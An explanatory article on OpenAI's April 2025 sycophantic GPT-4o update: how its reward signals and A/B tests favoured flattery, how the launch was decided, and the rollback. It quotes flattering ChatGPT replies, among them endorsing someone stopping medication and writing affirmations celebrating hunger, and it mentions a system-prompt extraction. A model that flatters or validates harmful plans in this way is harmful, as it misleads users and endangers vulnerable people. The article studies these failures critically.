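# ChatGPT's April 2025 sycophancy rollback and the August 2025 return of GPT-4o

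## How ChatGPT's manner is made, and what sycophancy means

In 2025, users of ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, twice got the company to undo a change in how the chatbot talked to them. In late April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because users mocked its flattery. On 7 August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered less. The older models vanished from consumer accounts with no notice period, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. Users protested at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Reddit that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and by 12 August every paying user could choose it again. In less than four months, users had objected to too much praise from one model and, at least partly, to too little from another. These may have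 been different users, but it is still not obvious what a company that wants to please its public should learn from both reactions.

### GPT-4o and its audience

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni". According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the model takes in text, sound, images and video, and produces text, sound and images. Subscribers got it first, followed by people on the free plan, whom ChatGPT switched to the older GPT-3.5 once they reached a message limit. ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users at that point, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*, and 500 million by the end of April 2025, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the withdrawn update.

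GPT-4o had an unusually long run. The independent researcher Yiwen Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 451 days from its release to the day GPT-5 took its place as the default, longer than any other default model except possibly the original one, which Wu leaves out of the comparison. From release to retirement Wu counts 641 days, ending on 13 February 2026, the date that OpenAI also gives in its release notes. (The 641 days are a plain calendar interval, so they include the few days in August 2025 when GPT-4o was missing.)

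ChatGPT uses its default model unless the user chooses another from a menu called the model picker. In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the default on all the main paid plans, according to TechRadar's *Why are ChatGPT model names so confusing?*, and subscribers could switch to several others, including some slower models for research or coding. Free users had fewer options, which BGR's *What The Heck Is OpenAI Doing With Its ChatGPT Models?* lists as limited use of GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and a "Think" option that opened a reasoning model. The April update changed the default, so it reached even people who had never thought about which model they used. When GPT-4o came back in August, it reached only paying users who chose it from the model picker.

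The name "GPT-4o" also covers a series of models. By early May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), which a user copied to OpenAI's forum, described the 27 March version as feeling "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" and using fewer emojis. The model that users wanted restored in August 2025 was therefore not the one OpenAI had launched fifteen months earlier.

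### How training gives a model its manner

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This teaches it grammar, facts and many styles, but no settled way of treating the person it is talking to. That manner comes from the next stage, post-training. OpenAI describes its own post-training in some detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

At the start of post-training, people or existing models write ideal responses to a broad range of requests, and the new model learns to produce similar ones. If the examples tend to open with a word of sympathy, the model's responses will too.

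OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI says it combines scores for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behavior, and whether users like the answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) explains one common way to build such a score. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, called the preference model, learns to predict those choices and can then score answers that no person has read.

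The weights matter as much as the signals. OpenAI's account contains no figures for them, but invented numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose that one answer corrects a user's mistake. It scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for how much users like it. Another answer glosses over the mistake and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 80 percent of the total, the correction wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If accuracy makes up 40 percent, the gloss wins by 0.78 to 0.66. The answers are the same in both cases, and at no point does anyone instruct the model to flatter. Training on the second set of weights would make it more flattering all the same. (The April 2025 update involved a shift in this balance.)

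After training, OpenAI can still adjust the model's manner through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI can rewrite the prompt in hours because this doesn't require a new round of training, which takes far longer. Users can add custom instructions, but OpenAI ranks its own system messages above anything a user writes. A system prompt can tell a model to be less effusive, but it doesn't remove the tendencies the model learned in training.

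### How OpenAI finds out what users like

Each ChatGPT answer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below it. OpenAI uses the clicks to train models and to judge new versions. Before general release, it runs A/B tests, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use with those of everyone else. OpenAI staff also talk to each candidate model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".

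In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI stated that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people finish what they came to do. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product was useful.

That inference is weak because people return both to a good doctor and to a friend who always takes their side, and a count of visits can't distinguish the two. Thumbs ratings have a different weakness, which is that users give them too early. Someone who has just read that her business plan is excellent can rate how pleasant that was to read, but she won't know for a year whether it was true. OpenAI conceded part of this after the April update, when it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". By August it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, which it did not describe.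 Vibe checks come closest to examining manner directly, but they depend on the taste of a few employees, which is hard to weigh against favorable metrics.

Researchers had suspected for some time that people rate answers more highly when the answers agree with them. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy, and tested which features predicted the answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, though no single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. In a separate test, crowdworkers usually preferred a reasoned correction of a misconception to a persuasive endorsement of it, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

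The 2023 result therefore shows a modest preference for agreement, and later work makes it look smaller still. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that, in the most lopsided of three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. When they preferred the more agreeable answer, the user was often right anyway. Neither study used ChatGPT's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The arithmetic above suggests that even a small preference may matter a great deal once training optimizes for it.

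### Sycophancy, warmth and validation

Public debate about GPT-4o has tended to confuse sycophancy, warmth and validation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests justify. Warmth is a friendly, caring tone. Validation means telling users that their feelings, beliefs or plans are right or reasonable, whether or not they are.

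An invented example helps to distinguish them. A user wants to borrow $60,000 for a van and start a mobile dog-grooming business. Her plan assumes she will groom twelve dogs a day, alone, at ninety minutes a dog. That is eighteen hours of work before any driving, so the income in her forecast is impossible. She asks ChatGPT for feedback on the plan.

| | Honest | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "Wanting to work for yourself makes sense, and you obviously know dogs. But twelve of them is an eighteen-hour day. Please don't sign for the loan yet. Shall we redo the numbers with five?" | "I love this! Your care for animals comes through on every page, and customers will feel it. Trust yourself and go for it." |
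| **Cold** | "Twelve dogs at ninety minutes each is eighteen hours. The forecast is impossible. Do not borrow on this basis." | "The plan is sound and the forecast is realistic. Proceed with the loan." |

The cold, sycophantic reply is easy to overlook because it has no compliments or exclamation marks. It does the user the same harm as the gushing one, since she takes the loan in both cases. Anyone who measured sycophancy by counting compliments would miss it and might well flag the warm, honest reply. The table also shows why a company can't cure sycophancy just by making its model less friendly, and why users who ask for a friendlier model aren't necessarily asking for a dishonest one.

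Both honest and sycophantic replies in the table can validate the user. The warm, honest reply validates her reasonable wish to be her own boss but rejects her forecast, while both sycophantic replies validate the forecast. The difference is whether the thing being validated deserves it, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues build their definition on this point. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They first assess how well the user's claim stands up, and only then how the model responded to it. Silence can also count as a failure if the claim needed a challenge.

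Sharma and colleagues use a looser definition, in which a model seeks human approval "in unwanted ways". This leaves open who must find them unwanted, since the dog groomer may want the gushing reply. Their test is more precise. They asked five AI assistants to comment on a piece of text, such as an argument or a poem, then asked again with one sentence added, for example that the user had written it or really disliked it. The text was identical, but the comments became kinder or harsher to suit the user.

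Such tests work best when there is a fact to check or a text that can be kept the same, and they are harder to apply to feelings. If a user writes that her sister has always resented her, nobody outside the family can verify it, and both "that must hurt" and "you're right, she's toxic" are kinds of support. OpenAI said the April update failed partly in this way because, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. Much of the later dispute between OpenAI and its users concerns emotional conversations like this one, where people can reasonably disagree about how much validation is too much.

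### What OpenAI's own rules required

OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy before these events. The 12 February version of its *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under this section, the substance of an answer to a factual question should not change with the user's phrasing. The model may show that it understands why someone holds a view, but it should not adopt the view just to agree. When users ask for criticism of their work, it should act as a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

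One of the worked examples is a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. The approved answer praises the poem's odd precision, suggests adding a sensory detail, and mentions that the lines don't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The rejected answer is also pleasant and says nothing plainly false, but it fails because it never mentions the syllables. In another example, the user asks about a definition of the electoral college and adds that it seems "kind of bad". The answer that OpenAI labels sycophantic calls the definition great, which contradicts the user. Apparently the company had empty praise in mind there as much as agreement.

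The same document says the model should be warm, empathetic and gentle. When a user announces in capital letters and exclamation marks that she has got into law school, the model should share her excitement. Congratulating her and then asking whether she is ready for all the work counts as a violation. So OpenAI wanted the model to be both warm and honest, as in the top left cell of the table. By default, though, it was meant to have the warmth of a colleague without the familiarity of a close friend.

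Some of these instructions are easier to override than others. The rule on sycophancy is a default that a user can set aside only explicitly, for example by asking for nothing except encouragement. The colleague's tone is a "guideline", a weaker default that can change in response to cues such as a casual greeting. A user who chats with ChatGPT as if it were a close friend can therefore lead it to act like one without asking, though it is still supposed to be honest.

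In February the rules still permitted white lies where a good conversational partner would need them, but with limits. For example, if a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the model must not assure him that she will. In the version of 11 April, OpenAI (2025) ruled out even the white lies that people tell to make each other feel better. The written rule thus became stricter two weeks before the company released the most flattering version of GPT-4o that users had seen.

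OpenAI had warned in the February text that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Its description of post-training suggests one possible reason. The reward signals measure several things, including whether an answer agrees with the Spec and whether users like the answer.

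## How the April 2025 update was trained and approved

OpenAI changed its mix of reward signals for the GPT-4o update that it began releasing on 24 April 2025. In a short post on 29 April, it blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a much longer account of how it had trained the model, which checks it had run and why it had gone ahead with the release. That account was more open about the decision than about the training. OpenAI did not give the weights of the reward signals, test scores or thresholds for release, and it called its diagnosis an "early assessment".

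Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reconstructed the launch in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts agree on the outline but differ on some points about how much OpenAI knew.

### Several changes in one model

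An update to GPT-4o often combines many small changes to the training process. OpenAI tests them separately, combines them in a single model, and then evaluates that model for launch. The candidate changes for April included better use of user feedback, fresher data, and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy when they were combined.

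As an example with invented numbers, suppose that training favors an honest answer over a flattering one by a margin of 0.20, and that each of three changes cuts the margin by 0.08. The honest answer still leads by 0.12 after one change and by 0.04 after two, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.04. Engineers who tested each change alone would find the honest answer still favored every time. To see the problem, they would have to test the combined model for flattery.

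OpenAI described how user feedback could make the model more sycophantic, but gave no such explanation for the other two changes, memory and fresher data. It had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

### The thumbs signal

The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not say what that signal consists of.

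Changing the weights can change which reply scores higher. In a second invented example, the honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have a weight of *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the honest reply's total is 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*, and the flattering reply's total is 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 2/7, or about 0.29, and the flattering reply scores higher when *w* is larger than that.

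| Weight on thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The order flips where the totals are equal, at *w* = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

This could have happened without OpenAI turning the primary signal down. If it left that signal at full strength and added thumbs feedback at four-tenths of that strength, thumbs feedback would make up 0.4/1.4 of the total, which is the same 0.29. The weakened influence OpenAI described was probably this drop in the primary signal's share of the total.

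The tipping point also varies between conversations. It equals the honest reply's lead on the primary signal, divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering reply's lead on thumbs. In the example, that is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. The honest reply should have a large lead on the primary signal when the question has a checkable answer. When someone asks whether her sister resents her, which no outsider can check, that lead may be only 0.02. With the same 0.5 lead on thumbs, the flattering reply then scores higher once thumbs make up about 4 percent of the weight. A thumbs weight of 0.1 could therefore be low enough for arithmetic homework but too high for questions about family conflict.

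Real training involves many possible answers, but the logic is similar. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask whether, among the answers a model gives before RLHF, those that endorse the user tend to earn more reward. If they do, training makes endorsement more common. To a first approximation, one can check this by comparing the average reward of endorsing answers with that of the others.

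This is a sound reason to suspect the thumbs signal, but OpenAI published no experiment that isolates it. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), it is often unclear whether an increase in sycophancy comes from the learned reward, the algorithm that optimizes for it, or both together. To isolate the thumbs signal's effect in the April update, someone would have to retrain the model with only that signal changed and compare the results, and only OpenAI has the means to do that.

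### Meta's trials with user reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a trial of this kind at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a model to predict which of the Meta chatbot's answers would receive a heart, or "Love", reaction. They then used the prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The three versions of the chatbot had Love reward weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

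Love reactions rose by 9.7 percent at the lower weight and 28 percent at the higher one, while the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent and 16 percent, respectively. Users gave love reactions to only about one answer in a thousand, so the absolute increases were small. The chatbot became bubblier, and the number of love reactions grew most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Training at the higher weight also led the chatbot to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving, in one case to a user who was typing gibberish. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8 percent of its answers, up from 0.7 percent. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so answers that included a goodbye had received more hearts than average.

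The Meta trial partly supports OpenAI's explanation, since it shows that even a modest weight on users' approval can change a chatbot's manner. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because Han and colleagues measured cheerfulness and helpfulness but did not test whether the chatbot agreed with false claims or praised bad plans. They did notice that their reward model sometimes penalized proper refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them, so a model trained on that reward alone would learn to avoid refusing.

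Another group at Meta gave such signals a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The group found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, and relied mainly on the choices of trained annotators. They ended up using predicted thumbs-up reactions only alongside predictions of whether the user would keep talking, to select sample answers for the model to imitate. In their view, how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning was still an open research question.

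### What else may have contributed

It isn't clear that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was new to OpenAI's training. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on this data. Three days earlier, it had described thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models to apply the Model Spec. Willison (2025) was surprised that the feedback appeared to be a new influence, since OpenAI had collected it for a couple of years.

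Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, discussed the matter in the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025). One of them explained that the company had trained the model to give answers that would earn more thumbs-up, and that this could cause sycophancy "if balanced incorrectly". OpenAI may already have used thumbs-up clicks in some form and made them a separate signal in April. This is a guess, but if it is right, earlier versions of GPT-4o might have had a milder form of the same fault.

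The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt OpenAI used at launch, which included instructions to adapt to the user's tone over the conversation and "try to match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, OpenAI had instructed the model to match the tone even of users with an inflated view of themselves. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, partly confirmed the prompt's role on X. He wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

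OpenAI did not list the launch prompt among the causes in its 2 May account. It said that it had rewritten the prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which relieved much of the problem, but that it still began replacing the model the next day. This suggests that the company didn't think the prompt was the whole explanation. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, made a similar point while answering questions on Reddit. She considered system prompts too blunt for teaching a model to disagree gracefully, and called the excessive weight on short-term feedback a mistake (VentureBeat, 2025).

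### The tests OpenAI ran before launch

Before most users saw the April update, OpenAI put it through its usual checks: offline evaluations, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by its own experts and a small A/B test. The company has acknowledged doubts only from the hands-on testing.

In an offline evaluation, OpenAI scores the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts, without live users. The sets cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The update's results generally looked good, even on the sets that test behavior, but OpenAI later admitted that these evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. For example, an evaluator who checks only whether a reply is friendly, clear and encouraging could give full marks to a warm, dishonest reply that ignores a mistake in the user's arithmetic.

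The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. It measured hallucination and deception too, but mainly to track progress over time. For models that might be the most capable yet, it adds tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it has people try to provoke the model into misbehaving. These tests were unlikely to expose the April update's sycophancy, which can harm users without malicious intent, such as a person who wants to hear that a bad investment is a good one.

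OpenAI's Model Spec forbade sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already developing sycophancy tests when it released the update, while Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI could also reasonably have started with the test that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023.

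In their brief for Georgetown Law, four former federal technology officials cite a Financial Times report from 10 April that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The cuts may have encouraged haste, but the officials have no evidence that they affected this update. More time would have helped little if OpenAI had spent it on the same tests.

### The A/B test and the version called HH

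According to the Times investigation, OpenAI engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Times cites four unnamed employees for this result. OpenAI itself wrote only that the A/B tests "seemed to indicate" that users liked the model.

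If the four employees are right, OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-up during training, picked the candidate that users liked best, and then treated their approval as a reason to launch. If users liked flattery, picking their favorite would tend to select a flattering model, even among candidates that weren't trained on thumbs ratings. The A/B test therefore couldn't serve as an independent check on the training. In Meta's trial, too, the version with the lowest helpfulness score received the most hearts. Han and colleagues recommended using their Love score to approve a release only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

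An A/B test can catch a training fault that lowers engagement. The twelfth version of Meta's character model won a suspiciously high 70.7 percent of comparisons scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7 percent of those scored by one trained on internal data. When Nie and colleagues tested it on real users, their measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent. They concluded that they had trained too hard on one signal and set a lower ceiling for later versions. The fault in HH apparently made people return more often, so it looked like an improvement in the same kind of test.

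Averages may also have hidden the complaints of a minority. A guest on the OpenAI Podcast said that only a small fraction of power users had flagged the flattery after launch, and that most users had not noticed it. If, hypothetically, 3 percent of the people in an A/B test found the new manner unbearable and the rest liked it slightly more than before, the average would go up. OpenAI conceded that its tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

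The attention to return visits had a history. Turley told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, when he was overseeing the update, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important yardstick. (It stayed one, and in October he declared a "Code Orange" over competition.)

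OpenAI had recent evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The findings appeared online in March 2025, a month before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The study was limited in what it could prove, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more, but it was another reason to be wary of measuring success by return visits.

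### The vibe check and the decision to launch

HH did worse with the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone and runs the vibe check. A member told the Times that the team found HH "off". The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's account of the same check is milder. It says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts can be true. The testers may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a formal finding, or OpenAI may never have asked them to look for it. But OpenAI's version suggests that the testers had only a vague unease,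 while the Times' sources say they had identified the problem as sycophancy. The Times' account depends on a few unnamed employees, at least one of them from the team whose judgment later proved right. OpenAI has published neither the Slack messages nor the testers' reports.

OpenAI wrote in a post that it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of "subjective flags" alone. The company launched the update because users had liked the model. In the same post, OpenAI called this decision "the wrong call".

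The decision to release the update was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. A few specialists disliked the model's manner, but a much larger group of ordinary users preferred the model, and specialists in tone will probably object to many harmless changes. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it could reverse a bad one. A guest on the OpenAI Podcast compared releasing models to releasing software, where frequent updates lower the stakes because a company can roll back whatever doesn't work.

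This reasoning gives too little weight to the testers, who could notice problems that the metrics didn't measure. They were the only people in the process whose job was to judge the model's manner against the Model Spec, and OpenAI knew it had no test for sycophancy. Their unease was therefore nearly all the evidence it had about sycophancy. Holding HH back for a few weeks to find out what felt wrong would have delayed some gains from a routine update, but releasing it exposed hundreds of millions of people to the fault, including some who acted on the model's advice before OpenAI could roll back the update.

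Neither OpenAI nor the Times names the person who approved the launch, although Turley was overseeing the update. The Georgetown Law brief lists this as an open question, along with what score a model needs before OpenAI will release it. On 25 April Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The mockery that followed led OpenAI to withdraw the update, HH, within days and to promise that concerns about a model's behavior could block future launches.

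### The emails of March 2025

The first warning came before HH was released to the public. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They said it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to several lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times on the record that the emails had alerted the company to a "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

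The emails are weak evidence of how common such conversations were. ChatGPT had so many users that even a rare experience could produce many emails, and people who believe they have discovered the secrets of the universe are more likely than most to write to a chief executive. According to the Times, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress, so the company couldn't easily have counted the cases.

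OpenAI released HH in late April, so neither its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings nor its launch prompt can explain the emails people wrote in March. The previous version, which employees called GG, came out in late March. Emails from the last days of that month may have been about GG, but earlier ones must have been about an older version. The Times reporters attribute the change to a series of updates early in the year that increased use of ChatGPT and made it behave more like a friend and confidant.

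Altman partly confirmed this after HH launched, when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic and annoying. GG was one of those updates, according to the Times. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it restored GG because it did not want to lose the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

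## The ridicule and the rollback, April and May 2025

Complaints about ChatGPT's praise predated HH. At the start of 2025, Reddit users were already writing about a "praise bias" that made critical feedback impossible to get, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, reported that users had complained for weeks before Altman responded. The complaints grew in scale in late April, as screenshots of the new version's flattery spread across social media in a single weekend.

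### Nine days in spring

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Altman promised fixes "asap" on X, and late that night the company changed the system prompt.

The rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it swapped the models. On Tuesday afternoon, Altman announced that the update was gone for all free users and said he hoped subscribers would follow the same day (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). OpenAI published its first explanation that night, 29 April. Jang took questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback, and the longer account followed on Friday 2 May.

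### The exchanges that spread

In the best-known example, a harmless one, a Reddit user proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius, praised it as "performance art disguised as a gag gift" and suggested investing $30,000. VentureBeat (2025) described the idea as a gag, so the user was probably testing how far the praise would go.

Josh Whiton, who calls himself an AI philosopher, also tested ChatGPT by asking about his IQ in misspelled and ungrammatical English. It estimated 130 to 145, though nothing in his message supported that number, and added that comparing him to most people "almost insults" the quality of his mind.

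A more alarming exchange came from AISafetyMemes, an X account that often criticizes AI. The account wrote to ChatGPT as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, and who believed the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the writer on taking control of their life and said it was proud of them. VentureBeat (2025) called the message an "example prompt" and said in a later article that the user was pretending. SiliconANGLE quoted a similar reply to a Reddit user who said he planned to stop his medication, but did not establish whether he meant it.

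In another test, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, described the exchange in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg.

The worst examples with a known origin were therefore staged. They are still evidence of danger, because ChatGPT saw only the text and would presumably have answered a person in real distress in much the same way. But they don't show how often that happened. The eating-disorder exchange is also weaker evidence about HH than the one about medication, because the user asked outright for affirmations. An earlier version might have given them too, and the only way to find out would be to test both versions with the same request.

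Reports from ordinary use were milder. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) wrote that when she asked for feedback on an outline, ChatGPT called her material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". One Reddit user described a friend who had been asking ChatGPT for relationship advice. The user thought it had once been good at this, but said it now told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. The story is second-hand, but it is closer to the emotional harm OpenAI later acknowledged than any of the staged tests.

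### Insincere, useless or dangerous

Many ordinary users objected that the praise was insincere. One X user said his sister, who had no technical background, found it hard to trust ChatGPT because it validated everything. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user described the praise as manipulation and complained that nobody outside the company could tell what had changed from one day to the next.

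Others found the model useless, because constant praise can't help anyone improve a draft. They also resented reading through compliments to reach the answer. Some shared instructions for curbing the flattery, and TechRadar printed two. One asked ChatGPT to stop commenting on the quality of the user's questions. The other, "Absolute Mode", told it to drop emojis, filler and conversational transitions. At least one user complained that the updated model ignored such instructions.

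Technologists worried more about danger. Willison told Goldman that people might make major life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, warned of manipulation. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive for about 72 hours in November 2023, thought any company that used A/B tests to shape a chatbot's personality would end up with one that flattered users. He saw the same thing in Microsoft's Copilot.

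Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was less concerned about the flattery itself than about OpenAI having trained and deployed a model whose goals differed from the ones the company wanted. The model plainly broke OpenAI's own Model Spec, and the mistake happened to be funny and easy to see. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, said people were talking about GPT-4o's sycophancy only because the model was so bad at it.

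People also disagreed about intent. The software developer Goedecke called the flattery a "dark pattern", a design that works against the user's interests, and kept that view when commenters replied that the AI companies hadn't intended it. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, reported that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the change on purpose and reversed it only because of the reaction. Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, disagreed. He blamed an error in training and evaluation, and said the people he knew who did this work were not thinking about user retention at all. That may be true of the trainers, but according to the Times, daily return visits were part of the case for HH.

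### What the new system prompt changed

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's system prompts, so Willison asked online whether anyone had captured the text before and after the Sunday fix. Pliny the Liberator had. Willison (2025) set the two versions side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*.

OpenAI removed the instructions to match the user's tone and "vibe" and to show "genuine curiosity". The new instructions told ChatGPT to "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user", to be direct and professional, and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

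OpenAI confirmed that the line about matching the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. Willison, who had at first presented the line as the cause of the whole problem, later added a correction.

A prompt doesn't remove the tendencies a model learned in training, so the new instruction could only counteract them. Suppose, with invented figures, that training made a flattering reply nine times as likely as an honest one, and that the new instruction cut those odds by a factor of six. The share of flattering replies would fall from 90 percent to 60 percent. If an earlier version of the model was equally likely to give either reply, the same instruction would lower its share of flattering replies to about 14 percent. OpenAI had to restore the earlier model to get the larger improvement.

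The new wording also addressed only part of the problem, because a model can avoid flattery and still tell an angry user that he is right to be angry. Adler also warned Goldman that telling a model not to be sycophantic may teach it only to avoid being sycophantic "when it'll be obvious".

### Did the rollback fix it?

After the rollback, CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought the reporter was a god. It replied that there is no evidence that any human is literally a deity. This was better than GPT-4o's reply in a screenshot from the weekend, which told a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". But one question about an obvious falsehood is an easy test. Two weeks after the update, Futurism saw little evidence that OpenAI had fixed anything. On 8 May, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler (2025) asked whether the problem had been fixed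 and what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one.

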